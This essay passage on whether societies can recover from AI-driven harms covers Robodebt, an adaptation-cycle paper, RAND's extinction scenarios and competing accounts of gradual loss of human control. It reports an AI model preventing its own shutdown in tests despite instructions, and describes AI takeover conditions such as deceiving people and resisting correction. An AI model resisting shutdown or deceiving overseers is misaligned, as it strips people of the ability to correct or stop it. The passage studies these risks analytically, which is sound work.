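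From 2016 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to calculate how much welfare recipients had been overpaid. The scheme spread each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights and compared it with their benefits, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. Recipients, lawyers and journalists objected for more than three years before the government conceded in court that the method was unlawful. It then agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, worth some A$720 million. The correction was slow, but people could still understand the error, judges could rule on it and ministers could switch the scheme off.

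A 2024 paper on societal adaptation by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues discusses election manipulation, cyberattacks, and the loss of control to AI decision-makers. It proposes a repeated cycle in which governments and other organisations identify and assess a risk, develop responses, and put them into practice. For a scheme like Robodebt, a response might be a rule that an official must check each debt, a quick right of appeal, or a fund for refunds. The cycle works only if the organisations carrying it out want to keep people in control and are still able to. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop people from gradually losing control.

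### RAND's extinction scenarios

A 2025 study by the research organisation RAND gives human adaptability its largest role. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to describe a scenario in which AI would conclusively be able to kill everyone. They did not estimate probabilities. They chose three dangers that could in principle end humanity, and each ran into a different difficulty:

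- **Nuclear war.** The world has about 12,000 warheads. Even if AI caused all of them to explode, people are so numerous and spread out that some would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the years of failed harvests.
- **Engineered diseases.** A disease would have to be almost perfectly lethal and reach isolated communities. If it killed 99.99 per cent of people, about 800,000 would remain, and AI would have to find them or stop them from rebuilding.
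- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. Enough of them could leave nowhere fit to live, but someone would have to make and release enormous quantities without being stopped.

Vermeer and colleagues could not show that AI could definitely cause extinction in any of these ways, but they could not rule it out for diseases or heating. They concluded that an AI system would need to aim to kill everyone, control important physical systems, be able to deceive or persuade people, and be able to keep running without human maintenance. These threats would also take time to develop, giving people a chance to respond.

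This is reassuring about extinction but much less so about collapse, because a disease that left 800,000 survivors would destroy every society on Earth. The study is also about whether people could survive an attack, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a threat that doesn't require one.

### Whether the record of past shocks applies

In Germany in 2022, and in most of the other shocks that societies withstood, the trouble came from outside the institutions that had to respond, nearly everyone involved wanted to recover, and governments could act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain willing and able to correct the harms AI causes. In each of the other accounts, at least one of those three conditions is missing.

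| Account | What it denies | What would support the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, slow part | Governments can see the problem and act on it | Official figures improve for years while independent checks get worse, and repeated reforms fail |
| Christiano, fast part | Everyone running essential systems wants recovery | AI systems in everyday use resist correction or shutdown |
| Kasirzadeh | The shock comes from outside, and society regains its strength before the next | Similar shocks do more damage each time and take longer to repair |
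| Kulveit and colleagues | All three | Organisations that limit AI keep losing to those that don't, and popular limits fail even after governments adopt them |
| RAND's scenarios | Everyone involved wants recovery | AI systems can maintain their own power and equipment, and work against people who try to stop them |

Some of these observations already have partial counterparts. In tests published in 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model prevented its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow it. A model disabling a script in a test is very different from a power company being unable to switch off its control system, but the result makes Christiano's denial harder to dismiss.

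The account by Kulveit and colleagues departs furthest from the historical record and is the hardest to test early, because its first stages look like success. Output grows, services improve and each organisation can give good reasons for its decisions. One figure to watch is labour's share of American output, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 60 per cent for more than a century. A large, lasting fall would show that the economy needed people less, but not that people had lost political influence.

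Whether people could still reverse the change is a separate question. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have handed enough work to AI, they may have no other way to get it done, and almost everyone who is doing anything, including AI systems, would oppose going back. An agency can test for the first problem by switching off an AI system for a day each year and seeing whether its staff can still do the work.
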